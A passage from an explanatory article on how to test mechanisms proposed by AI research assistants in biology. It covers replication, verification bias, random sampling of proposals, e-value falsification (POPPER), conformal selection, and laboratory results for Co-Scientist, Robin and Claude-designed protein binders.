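A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. The effect may occur only under narrower conditions than the original researchers thought, or the second laboratory may have made a mistake. The project also chose prominent papers and could complete only a quarter of the planned experiments, so 46% is not the replication rate for biology as a whole. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, conclude that cancer researchers currently recommend many irreproducible findings for further development, but that the project did not settle how often they discard real effects.

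Laboratories in Brazil later repeated 45 experiments from the country's biomedical papers. Twelve (27%) met at least half of the criteria for success, although some replications were too small to be conclusive.

A second test is worth doing because false mechanisms can pass the first. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposed mechanisms are true, and that an experiment supports 80% of true mechanisms and 10% of false ones. It will support 16 true mechanisms and 8 false ones, so a third of the supported mechanisms will be wrong. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's errors, about 13 true mechanisms and 1 false one will pass both, and about 94% of the mechanisms that pass will be true.

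The second test helps much less if it shares the first one's weaknesses. If the 8 false results came from a flaw in the laboratory's tool, repeating the experiment with the same tool would produce all 8 again. Only 62% of the mechanisms that passed both tests would be true, which is no better than after one test. Errington and colleagues point out that a finding can be replicable but invalid if every experiment has the same shortcoming.

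RNA interference is a tool of this kind, because another laboratory using the same RNA sequence could destroy the same unintended messages. Sheltzer's team therefore varies its methods, cutting each gene in several places and sometimes using a form of CRISPR that reduces a gene's activity without cutting it. Reducing activity also helps with another weakness of deletion, which is that it removes all of the protein. A drug typically suppresses its target by 90% to 98%, and a cell with a little of a protein left may behave very differently from a cell with none.

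## Which proposals should be tested when only a few can be?

In the running example, the database doesn't cover 960 of the assistant's proposals. A laboratory that can run only 24 experiments will probably test the 24 proposals the assistant ranks highest. This is a good way to find true mechanisms, but the success rate applies only to the top of the list. The laboratory would learn nothing about the other 936 proposals, including how many of them are true.

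### The patients nobody checked

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only if a scan looks abnormal, so few people with normal scans ever learn whether the scan was right. Begg and Greenes described the resulting error, *verification bias*, in 1983 and proposed a correction. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an invented example with 500 patients:

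| | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated cancers among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, so its sensitivity seems to be 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy. If patients without a biopsy have cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result, the scan caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

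Verification bias is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

The share of abnormal scans that turn out to be cancer, 50 out of 75, needs no correction if doctors decide whom to biopsy from the scan result alone. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that this share becomes biased too when doctors also consider other information about the patient. Likewise, if a biologist looks through the top 100 proposals and tests the 24 that seem most plausible, the hit rate depends on the biologist's choices as well as the assistant's ranking.

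### Two ways to spend 24 experiments

Suppose that 202 of the 960 uncovered proposals are true: 9 of the 12 ranked highest, 6 of the next 12, and 187 of the other 936. The laboratory doesn't know these figures, but assume for simplicity that its experiments always give the right answer. It could test the top 24, or it could test the top 12 and draw another 12 at random from the remaining 948. On average, between two and three of the random ones will be true. If two are, the results compare as follows:

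| | Top 24 | Top 12 and 12 at random |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanisms found | 15 | 11 |
| Hit rate among the top-ranked proposals tested | 63% | 75% |
| True mechanisms among the rest | Anywhere from 0 to 936 | About 158 (95% interval 45 to 425) |
| Precision for all 960 | Anywhere from 2% to 99% | About 17% (6% to 45%) |

The second design finds four fewer true mechanisms, but only it provides information about the rest of the list. Its estimate of 17% is reasonably close to the true 21%. With the first design, every true mechanism the laboratory knows about comes from the top of the ranking, so the ranking seems to have missed nothing, even though 187 true mechanisms are outside the top 24.

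The laboratory has to report the results from the two halves of the second design separately, because the combined hit rate of 11 out of 24 doesn't estimate the hit rate for either the top of the list or the whole list.

Even if all 12 random proposals fail, many of the others could be true. The highest rate *p* that is still compatible with 12 failures, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^{12} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 22\%.$$

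Up to about 209 of the 948 could therefore be true. The rule of three, a common shortcut, gives 3/*n* as the upper limit after *n* failures, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples larger than 30. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 failures in a row.

Small samples also make the hit rate at the top uncertain. If the laboratory used 15 successes out of 24 to predict how similar top-ranked proposals would do, the Wilson interval would run from 43% to 79%. Chemists who use computers to search for drug molecules have the same difficulty, because they typically test only dozens of the top-ranked molecules. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports tests of 1,521 molecules, done to get a clearer answer. Based on that study's simulations, the blog post *virtual screening validated* suggests that more than 100 tests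 may be a good minimum.

### Giving every proposal a known chance

The laboratory can also favor promising proposals without ignoring the others. It assigns every proposal a probability of being tested, draws the sample by those probabilities, and counts each success as one divided by its probability. For example:

| Rank | Proposals | Tests | Chance of a test | Successes | Each success counts as | Estimated true |
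|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 60 | 12 | 20% | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| 61–360 | 300 | 6 | 2% | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 361–960 | 600 | 6 | 1% | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 960 | 24 | | 11 | | 240 |

The raw hit rate is 11/24, or 46%, but the weighted estimate is 240/960, or 25%. The weighted estimate is unbiased, which means that it would equal the true number on average over many repeated draws. The calculation is the same as weighting gold answers by their chance of being in the database, except that the laboratory sets the probabilities itself and doesn't have to guess how curators behave. It must then test every proposal it draws, including the inconvenient ones.

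An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one experiment. If the single success in the bottom group had been a failure, the estimate would have fallen from 240 to 140.

Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which about 10% had the definitive test. The chance of being tested rose from 0.6% for patients in the lowest tenth of screening scores to 34% for those in the highest tenth. Across 2,000 simulations, the AUROC corrected for verification bias averaged 0.758, close to the true 0.750. But the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86, a range about as wide as in a study of 100 patients without that bias. Testing more patients didn't help if almost none of the extra ones had low scores.

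The laboratory should therefore avoid giving proposals in large groups a very small probability of being tested. Moving six tests from the top group to the bottom one would halve the weight of each success in the bottom group, from 100 to 50. The laboratory would then make about four fewer discoveries in the top group and about one more in the bottom group.

### Planning a fair test

*Prospective validation* means testing a proposal in an experiment that begins after the proposal is fixed, when nobody knows the result. Zitnik and colleagues write that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal".

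Before the first experiment, the laboratory should deposit a dated copy of the full list of proposals, their ranking, the method of choosing among them and the definition of success. For the proposal that drug D reduces scarring by blocking enzyme E, success might mean that collagen falls by at least 30% in ordinary cells and by less than 10% in cells with a drug-resistant form of E. Without this definition, someone could later count a 5% drop, or a drop in another protein, as a success.

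The people who run the experiments and analyze the results shouldn't know where each proposal came from or how highly the assistant ranked it. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) found that such blinding is uncommon, and that studies without it tend to report larger effects and more significant results. *Reporting animal research* cites reviews of animal experiments in which a lack of precautions such as blinding and randomization inflated effects by as much as 30% to 45%. Under its guidelines, researchers should state who knew, at each stage from allocation to data analysis, which animals received which treatment.

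A hit rate also needs a comparison, so the laboratory can test proposals from experts and from a popularity baseline alongside the assistant's. It can add mechanisms picked at random. Those picked from the assistant's list show whether its ranking helps, and those the assistant did not propose show whether the list is better than guessing.

*Rationally Minimizing Natural Product Libraries Using Mass Spectrometry* compares a method of selecting extracts with random selection. The researchers chose 50 of 1,439 natural extracts to cover as many types of chemical structure as possible, and 22% of the 50 were active against a malaria parasite. They also drew 1,000 random sets of 50, and in half of these sets between 8% and 14% of the extracts were active. The 22% would be hard to interpret without the random sets, because random selection from a collection with many active extracts could produce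 the same rate.

Twenty-four experiments are too few for many comparisons. Suppose 8 of 12 proposals from the assistant succeed and 4 of 12 from experts do. Two equally good sources would produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 67% and 33% requires about 34 proposals from each source. With 24 tests, the laboratory should probably make only one comparison. Random draws from the list are a good comparison group because they also show what the untested proposals are like.

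Finally, the laboratory should report every result, including failures, inconclusive tests and abandoned experiments. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* explains that chemical reaction databases systematically leave out failed attempts, so models trained on them make confident but wrong predictions about unfamiliar molecules.

### Repeated attempts to prove a proposal wrong

An assistant could also check its proposals against existing data before anyone runs a new experiment. But an agent that tries enough analyses will eventually find apparent support for almost any proposal. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPPER, a system designed to limit this risk.

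POPPER starts from a *null hypothesis*, such as "this gene does not regulate that protein". One language model agent predicts something that should hold in the data if the null hypothesis is true, and designs a test of that prediction. Another agent writes and runs the code for the test and returns a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true. POPPER then converts the p-value into an *e-value*.

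An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that give no profit on average if the null hypothesis is true. Multiplying e-values corresponds to betting the whole payout on the next test. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that Ville's inequality then limits the false-positive rate at every point in the sequence. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. POPPER can therefore stop as soon as the product reaches 10 and still keep its false-positive rate to at most 10%. Stopping as soon as an ordinary p-value falls below its threshold would raise that rate.

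POPPER's conversion formula is

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \quad \text{which is } \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p}} \text{ when } \kappa = 0.5.$$

Huang and colleagues give an example in which the agents tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The published totals fit the formula with κ = 0.5 if the third test, which produced no result, counts as *p* = 1:

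| Round | What the agents tested | p-value | e-value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether ZAP70's protein binds to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Whether ZAP70's activity correlates with that of the pathway's genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Whether inherited variants that affect ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway | None | 0.5 | 1.3 |
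| 4 | Whether rare variants of ZAP70 go with immune traits related to interleukin-2 | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

The total passed 10 in the fourth round, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

### How reliable is POPPER?

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 published findings from six fields and on two sets of 20 genes that a large CRISPR screen had linked to immune signals. They made false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses, close to its 10% target, and 58% to 64% of the true ones. When the researchers used Ronald Fisher's older method to combine the p-values, the error rate rose to between 17% and 31%.

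Nine computational biologists worked on 18 of the interleukin-2 tasks. They had similar error rates and took almost ten times as long, but with so few tasks, a considerable difference in error rates could go undetected.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The null hypothesis must imply whatever the agents test, the agents must not choose a test because they know how its data will turn out, and the decision to stop may depend only on results already seen.

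The first assumption is doubtful even in the ZAP70 example. ZAP70 is mainly active in certain immune cells, including the T cells that make interleukin-2, so tissues with more of these cells could show a correlation whether or not ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2. A separate model checks each test for relevance, and without this check the error rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses was 34%. But the checker rated 85% of a sample of tests as strongly implied by the main hypothesis, while human raters gave only 77% that rating. The error rates were also measured on shuffled data, where most such misleading correlations disappear, so they may be higher for false hypotheses tested on real data.

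A biased record can break the assumptions too. POPPER doesn't need a gold set to calculate its e-values, but in the databases it analyzes, a protein may have many recorded partners only because it has been studied more than others. The design agent sees only the names of the tables and columns, but its language model may have memorized papers based on the same data, so the agent could choose tests that those papers already showed would succeed.

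The choice of model also mattered. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. Newer models have replaced all those in the study, and may design better tests or have memorized more of the data.

### A low error rate can still leave many false discoveries

Huang and colleagues point out that a 10% error rate doesn't mean 90% of the accepted hypotheses are true. If POPPER checked all 960 uncovered proposals and accepted 58% of the 202 true ones and 10% of the 758 false ones, 39% of those it accepted would be false.

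The *false discovery rate* is the average share of false discoveries among the proposals selected. Huang and colleagues suggest controlling it with e-BH, which selects *k* proposals out of *m* only if each has an e-value of at least *m*/(*qk*), where *q* is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. With 960 proposals and *q* = 10%, a proposal selected alone would need an e-value of at least 9,600. ZAP70's e-value of 31 would qualify only if more than 300 proposals had e-values at least that high. POPPER would have to keep testing long after its total reached 10. Huang and colleagues have not yet evaluated this use.

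*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) observes that research on AI scientists in general has not systematically assessed how reliable the findings are or offered provable guarantees.

### Using known answers to choose a shortlist

*Conformal selection* uses labeled cases to choose a shortlist with a limited false discovery rate. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) introduced the method for problems such as choosing drug molecules to test. It works with any program that scores candidates. The limit holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores lead to short or empty lists.

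For each new proposal, the method counts how many labeled cases are known to be false and yet score at least as high. If there are *n* labeled cases altogether, then, in a simple version,

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of false cases scoring at least as high}}{n + 1}.$$

A small *p* means that false proposals rarely score this well. The method then finds the largest *R* such that at least *R* of the *m* new proposals have *p* ≤ *qR*/*m*, and selects those proposals.

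Jin and Candès tested this on about 41,000 molecules, of which roughly 3% were active against HIV. They averaged the results over 100 random divisions of the data:

| Target for the false discovery rate | Actual rate | Active molecules found | Average number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 8% | 27 |
| 20% | 19.6% | 17% | 64 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 41% | 240 |

The method kept the false discovery rate within its targets, but it missed most of the active molecules when the target was strict. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that this rate is an average over repeated use, so the share of false discoveries in a single shortlist can exceed the target.

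Forty gold answers are far too few for the running example. The smallest possible *p* is 1/41, so at a target of 10% the method selects either at least 235 of the 960 proposals or none. To produce a shortlist of 24, it would need at least 399 labeled cases.

### What a biased gold set does to the shortlist

Conformal selection assumes that the labeled and new cases are *exchangeable*, which they are if both are random draws from the same population. Jin and Candès warn that this can fail when researchers have chosen which drugs to screen. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, calculated how badly. If a share *a* of the labeled cases and a share *b* of the new ones are false, the false discovery rate in large samples can be as high as

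$$b \times \min(1,\, q/a).$$

In the running example, 25% of the gold cases and 79% of the uncovered proposals are false. With a target of 10%, the false discovery rate could therefore be as high as 0.79 × 0.10/0.25, or about 32%, even if false proposals score the same in both groups.

A variant avoids this problem by comparing new proposals only with the false labeled cases and replacing *n* in the formula with the number of false cases. But the gold set contains only ten false cases, so the method would select either none of the 960 proposals or at least 873 of them.

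The variant also fails if false proposals score differently in the two groups, as they might if an assistant is more confident about unfamiliar mechanisms. Choi constructed an extreme example with 999 false labeled cases, in which 1.5% of the false candidates had unusually high scores and the false discovery rate was at least 82% instead of 10%.

Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, found a similar failure in real data. They used conformal selection to find molecules that dissolve readily in fat, with a target false discovery rate of 20%. The rate was 30% when the labeled molecules had familiar chemical structures and the new ones did not. When the labeled molecules also had unfamiliar structures, the rate was consistent with the target.

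*Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) corrects for differences between labeled and unlabeled cases by weighting the labeled ones. This works if the bias depends only on features the evaluator has recorded and the evaluator knows how strongly it depends on them. Neither condition is likely to hold for DrugMechDB, where inclusion depends on whether someone happened to write a suitable summary.

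Choi's remedy is to test a random sample of the new proposals and use the results as the labeled cases. The 12 random tests in the earlier example would satisfy the assumption, but with so few, conformal selection would have to select either none of the 936 untested proposals or at least 720 of them. A laboratory needs hundreds of random tests to get a short list from this method.

### Should a laboratory test proposals it doesn't believe in?

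A laboratory looking for a treatment may reasonably object to so much random testing, because each experiment on a random proposal is one it can't use on a promising one. In the running example, the laboratory missed four of 15 discoveries by choosing half its proposals at random. Srivastava and Kassetty's results support the objection. When they could test only 15% of the new molecules, choosing those with the highest predictions gave a hit rate of 62%, compared with 22% among all the molecules. Excluding molecules with uncertain predictions lowered the hit rate by about two percentage points.

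But the researchers could tell how well the ranking worked only because they already had measurements for every molecule. A laboratory that tests only the top-ranked proposals can't tell whether they succeed because the ranking is good or because most proposals on the list are true. It also can't tell where to stop testing, because if 63% of the top 24 succeed, the next 100 may succeed nearly as often or almost never.

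Drug researchers have found it useful to know how the hit rate changes with a computer's scores. The review *G protein-coupled receptors* describes a search through 138 million molecules for ones that bind to a dopamine receptor. The hit rate fell steadily as the scores got worse, and from this curve the researchers estimated that about 1 in 873 molecules binds reasonably strongly, or about 158,000 in total, far more than anyone could test.

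Always testing the favorites also affects later research. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* calls chemists' preference for familiar reactions a rational strategy, but says the resulting bias severely limits how useful the published record is for predicting new reactions.

The right choice depends on how the laboratory will use the results. If it needs one good drug candidate and will not use the assistant again, it should test the top 24 and report that 15 of the 24 highest-ranked proposals succeeded. If it plans to use the assistant for years, or wants to publish a precision for the whole list, it is probably worth giving up a few discoveries to test some proposals chosen at random. These tests can take less work than the others, because a proposal fails as soon as one necessary link does. If deleting enzyme E leaves collagen unchanged,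 the laboratory doesn't need to make a drug-resistant version of E.

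## What have laboratory tests of AI proposals shown so far?

Most laboratories that have tested AI proposals were looking for discoveries, so they tested the proposals that seemed most promising. Several worked, but nearly all the experiments tested outcomes rather than mechanisms, so they provide little evidence of how often the proposed mechanisms are correct.

The table compares the main tests. Google's assistant Co-Scientist also explained how pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species. Robin comes from FutureHouse, a nonprofit AI research organization. In the last test, Anthropic's Claude models designed small proteins meant to attach to other proteins. These designs are not mechanisms, but the test is a useful contrast because it covered far more proposals.

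| Test | Proposals | Who chose those tested | Tested | Supported | Comparison | What the experiment tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukemia drugs | 30 top-ranked | Experts | 5 | 3 | Untreated cells | Outcome |
| Co-Scientist, liver scarring drugs | 3 | Co-Scientist | 3 | 2 | Two drugs chosen by a researcher, neither of which worked | Outcome, with some measurements of mechanism |
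| Robin, eye disease drugs, first round | 30 | Researchers, from the top of Robin's ranking | 5 | At least 1 | Cells given only the solvent | Outcome, with a follow-up on gene activity |
| Robin, second round | A new set | Researchers | 10 | At least 1 | Cells given only the solvent | Outcome |
| Claude, protein binders | 30 per target in each run | Claude | 1,320 | 354 | Earlier design campaigns | Outcome (binding) |

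### Leukemia drugs picked by experts

Google's researchers asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. In the 2025 preprint, experts reportedly picked five of the 30 top-ranked proposals, and three of the five stopped leukemia cell lines from multiplying. The tests checked only for this effect, not how the drugs produced it.

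Three of the five drugs tested were effective, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 23% to 88% for the share of effective drugs among all 30. That interval treats the five as a random sample, but the experts presumably picked drugs they expected to work. If we assume nothing about the other 25, anywhere from 3 to 28 drugs on the list could be effective. The experts' selection may also explain some of the success, and testing five more drugs drawn at random from the list would have shown how much it helped.

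Two of the candidates, binimetinib and pacritinib, already had preclinical evidence of activity against this leukemia, so a success with either is closer to a replication than a discovery. KIRA6 was a harder test because the researchers classed its use against this leukemia as completely new. This laboratory compound blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with badly folded proteins, and it reportedly inhibited leukemia cells too.

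KIRA6 may have stopped these cells from growing because they need IRE1α. But it also blocks KIT, a kinase that passes on growth signals in many leukemias, and that could have stopped them instead. Lin and colleagues tested other cancer drugs on cells that lacked the drugs' targets. Giving KIRA6 to cells without IRE1α would similarly test whether it can stop growth without acting on IRE1α.

The version published in *Nature* in May 2026 also covers drug combinations that have a larger effect than the drugs' separate effects would predict. Such a result can suggest that two drugs act on different processes, but it doesn't identify those processes. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of AI systems that carry out experiments, notes that expert scientists guided this work and decided which experiments came first. It treats the results as evidence for the hypotheses tested, not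 as evidence that the drugs work in patients. The researchers agree that the drugs still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Three drugs against liver scarring

The liver test is smaller but in one way better designed. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, asked Co-Scientist for exactly three drugs and tested all three, so nobody chose which of its proposals to test. He also tested two drugs that he chose because they were prominent in the literature on liver scarring. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that two of Co-Scientist's three drugs blocked scarring in live human liver cells and that neither of Peltz's did.

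This result is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses drugs better than an expert. If two of the five drugs were going to work whoever chose them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three picks by chance 30% of the time. Peltz's rule was also close to a popularity baseline, which is a useful comparison but not the same as an expert's best guess.

*AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* covers 14 drugs and describes five as effective against scarring, so at least three of the 11 drugs that Co-Scientist did not suggest also worked. If only those five worked, three drugs drawn at random from the 14 would include at least two effective ones about 27% of the time. The other 11 drugs were probably not chosen at random either, so it would be harder for Co-Scientist's suggestions to outperform them than to outperform random picks.

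Co-Scientist's suggestions did contain the start of a mechanism. All three drugs act on enzymes that modify *chromatin*, the package of DNA and proteins in a cell's nucleus, and so affect which genes are active. When the researchers exposed the liver cells to TGFβ, a signaling protein that promotes scarring, all five effective drugs reduced the resulting changes in chromatin structure. The researchers conclude that such changes play an important role in the disease.

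This tests more than the outcome, but it doesn't settle whether the chromatin changes contribute to scarring. Two of the five drugs weakened TGFβ's signal inside the cell, which could reduce all of the signal's effects, including chromatin changes that don't contribute to scarring. The comparison would be more informative if the nine other drugs had not affected chromatin, because a drug that prevented the chromatin changes without preventing scarring would be evidence against the explanation.

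Co-Scientist's best suggestion was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, which reduced the chromatin changes by 91%. Vorinostat blocks enzymes that modify chromatin, so this result may show little more than that the drug reached its targets. Google DeepMind's account describes the same 91% as the share of a damage response that vorinostat blocked. Neither description means that scarring fell by 91%. To test whether vorinostat prevents scarring by blocking these enzymes, a laboratory could give the cells vorinostat-resistant versions of them and see whether the drug still prevents scarring. This would be laborious because vorinostat blocks several of the enzymes.

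### Robin's drug for a disease of the retina

Dry age-related macular degeneration damages the center of the retina and is a leading cause of blindness. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave their AI assistant, Robin, only the name of the disease. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten possible disease mechanisms, and had a language model compare them in pairs. The top-ranked mechanism involved the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that keeps the retina working partly by engulfing worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed drugs to increase this engulfing.

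The full proposal is a chain:

ripasudil → less ROCK activity → more engulfing → slower loss of vision

Robin reached ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, in two rounds. It first ranked 30 candidates, and the researchers tested the top five. One of them, the laboratory compound Y-27632, increased engulfing. Y-27632 blocks ROCK, a kinase that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin then proposed more drugs, the researchers tested ten, and ripasudil did best.

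*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse's announcement (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), reports that the first round tested ten drugs, while the preprint reports five. The preprint's count is probably right, because it names all five. If Y-27632 was the only success, the first round's hit rate was 20% with five drugs or 10% with ten.

The experiment measured one part of the chain, the drug's effect on engulfing. The cells received a drug for one hour and then fluorescent beads for three. Robin had suggested using labeled pieces of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads because they were available. This choice could affect how to interpret the results for drugs that failed. For example, another candidate, MFGE8, is a protein that helps cells recognize the worn-out pieces, and beads may lack the surface signals it attaches to. A negative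 result for MFGE8 would therefore be weak evidence about what it does in the eye.

Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while the human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts have to decide which signals come from single living cells and which from debris, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can affect the conclusions. Robin can combine ten separate analyses to reduce the effect of random variation between runs, but this doesn't help if all ten make the same questionable choice. The trade publication Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Robin's conclusions from the same raw data, but for ripasudil, the preprint supports this only for the direction of the effect, not its size.

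### What the follow-up experiment found

To find out how the drug works, Robin also proposed measuring which genes change their activity in treated cells. The researchers did this with Y-27632, not ripasudil. The activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of cells, rose threefold. Ghareeb and colleagues call ABCA1 a possible new drug target.

The adjusted p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁸³, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise, but the p-value doesn't show how the rise is related to engulfing. ABCA1 could help cells engulf more, engulfing could switch on ABCA1, or blocking ROCK could cause both independently. Ghareeb and colleagues say that further work must establish whether the changes in gene activity are specific to Y-27632 or would follow any treatment that increases engulfing. A more direct test of ABCA1's role would be to disable it and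 add the drug again. If the cells still engulfed more, the drug's effect on engulfing would not depend on ABCA1.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, warns about this gap in general terms. An agent can follow a correct protocol, get a real measurement and still give an explanation that the measurement doesn't support, and the laboratory equipment won't catch the mistake.

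The evidence for ROCK itself is somewhat better. Y-27632 and ripasudil are chemically different, and both increased engulfing, as we would expect if ROCK were the relevant target. But two kinase inhibitors can share a second target, so testing with a drug-resistant form of ROCK would still be better.

Before the study appeared in *Nature*, the researchers added tests in primary human cells, which come directly from tissue instead of from a long-established cell line. The May 2026 update to Rodriques and colleagues' announcement also describes a second mechanism that Robin proposed, in which the experimental compound KL001 increases engulfing by changing the cells' daily rhythm. KL001 acts on cryptochromes, which are proteins in the cell's clock. If this explanation is right, KL001 should not increase engulfing in cells without cryptochromes.

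### Was Robin's idea new?

The preprint says nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that critics soon pointed to earlier work, including a 2017 review, that suggested ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Tran that "anyone in the field would have known" the hypothesis was meaningful.

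FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed these drugs for the *dry* form of the disease. According to the preprint, the earlier proposals concerned the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow, and similar diseases. Ali Ghareeb, an ophthalmologist and one of Robin's developers, told Tran that the two forms share early changes but diverge substantially as they advance. This distinction is reasonable and makes the proposal new in a narrow sense.

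Earlier findings about engulfing matter more for judging the experiment. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 makes poorly performing human retinal cells engulf more. The first round therefore partly repeated a published result, and in the second, another drug of the same class had the same effect. The untested idea was that more engulfing would help patients with dry macular degeneration, which an experiment on cells in a dish could not test. FutureHouse's researchers also say that the drug needs further validation before anyone can consider it a treatment.

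### Checking hypotheses in patient data and in yeast

Researchers can check some assistants' claims against existing records. *OpenScientist* (2026) describes an open-source assistant that investigates questions set by medical researchers. In one case study, the assistant proposed hypotheses about how multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, progresses from stage to stage. Scripps AI Enablement, which maintains a guide to such tools, reports that the hypotheses held up in a separate group of 162 patients. OpenScientist also correctly rejected patterns in a randomized control data set.

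These are good checks against chance, but they can't show what causes the disease to progress, because a pattern can reappear in new patients without being causal.

A laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden experiments on yeast, so it can intervene in the organism it studies. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system that combines language models, automated reasoning and a laboratory robot called Eve. The developers gave it information about the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with the results of earlier studies. The system proposes hypotheses, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and revises the hypotheses. Ross King, who leads the work, says that humans still set the research priorities and interpret the wider significance of the results.

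Yeast is promising for measuring how often an AI assistant is right, because it grows quickly and biologists can easily delete its genes. A robot can also log each failure without extra work. Wik's article, the university's announcement, omits how many hypotheses the system tested and how many failed, so it supports the claim that the system can make discoveries but can't be used to calculate a success rate.

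### An explanation for a failed colitis trial

An assistant can also propose a mechanism for something that has already happened. Vixarelimab, an antibody that blocks a receptor involved in inflammation, had limited success in a trial against ulcerative colitis, a disease that inflames the large intestine. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, published in *Science* in 2026, presents a team of AI agents that suggested why. Several inflammatory signals use a shared receptor part called gp130, so when the drug blocks one, the others may still cause inflammation.

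Signaling redundancy is a plausible explanation, and it is common in biology. But the agents knew the trial's result before they explained it, so the explanation's agreement with that result is only weak evidence for it. The trial could also have failed because the dose was too low or because the blocked receptor matters less in colitis than the developers thought. Stanford's page calls redundancy a possible explanation and says the system's hypotheses need further testing.

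A laboratory could first test this explanation in inflamed intestinal tissue from patients. If the explanation is right, vixarelimab alone should do little, and blocking gp130 as well should reduce the inflammation further. That result would not rule out the other reasons for the trial's failure, but if blocking gp130 made no difference, that would count strongly against this explanation.

### 354 binders from 1,320 designs

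Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a much larger test than any of the drug studies. Two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed *minibinders*, small proteins meant to attach tightly to a target protein. Claude chose where on each target the minibinders should attach, ran specialized design programs and submitted 30 designs per target in each run. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

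Of the 1,320 designs Claude submitted, 354 (27%) bound to their targets. Anthropic counted the failures too, so this hit rate covers every submission. Claude had already screened its candidates by computer and submitted only the best, so the rate excludes the candidates it rejected.

The hit rate ranged from 0% to 90% across targets, so designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to hold on to, had confirmed binding. The Wilson interval for 354 hits out of 1,320 designs is 24% to 29%, but this is too narrow for predicting results on new targets. With 15 targets and an average of 88 designs for each, a correlation of 0.2 within targets would make the 1,320 designs about as informative as 72 independent ones and widen the interval to 18% to 38%.

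Anthropic gives a success rate of 10% to 15% as typical for such campaigns, based on a public collection of results. Those campaigns involved other targets, so some of Claude's advantage could come from having easier targets. The comparison for RBX1, a protein that helps destroy other proteins, is fairer because the target was the same. In one set of Mythos Preview runs, 40% of the designs bound RBX1, compared with 3.7% of the entries in a design competition run by Adaptyv Bio.

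Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview did better when it worked on one target at a time (35.1%) than when it worked on all of them at once (26.7%). The one-at-a-time test included two targets that the other test did not, and it had more than twice the computing budget per target, so the difference may not be due to the narrower focus.

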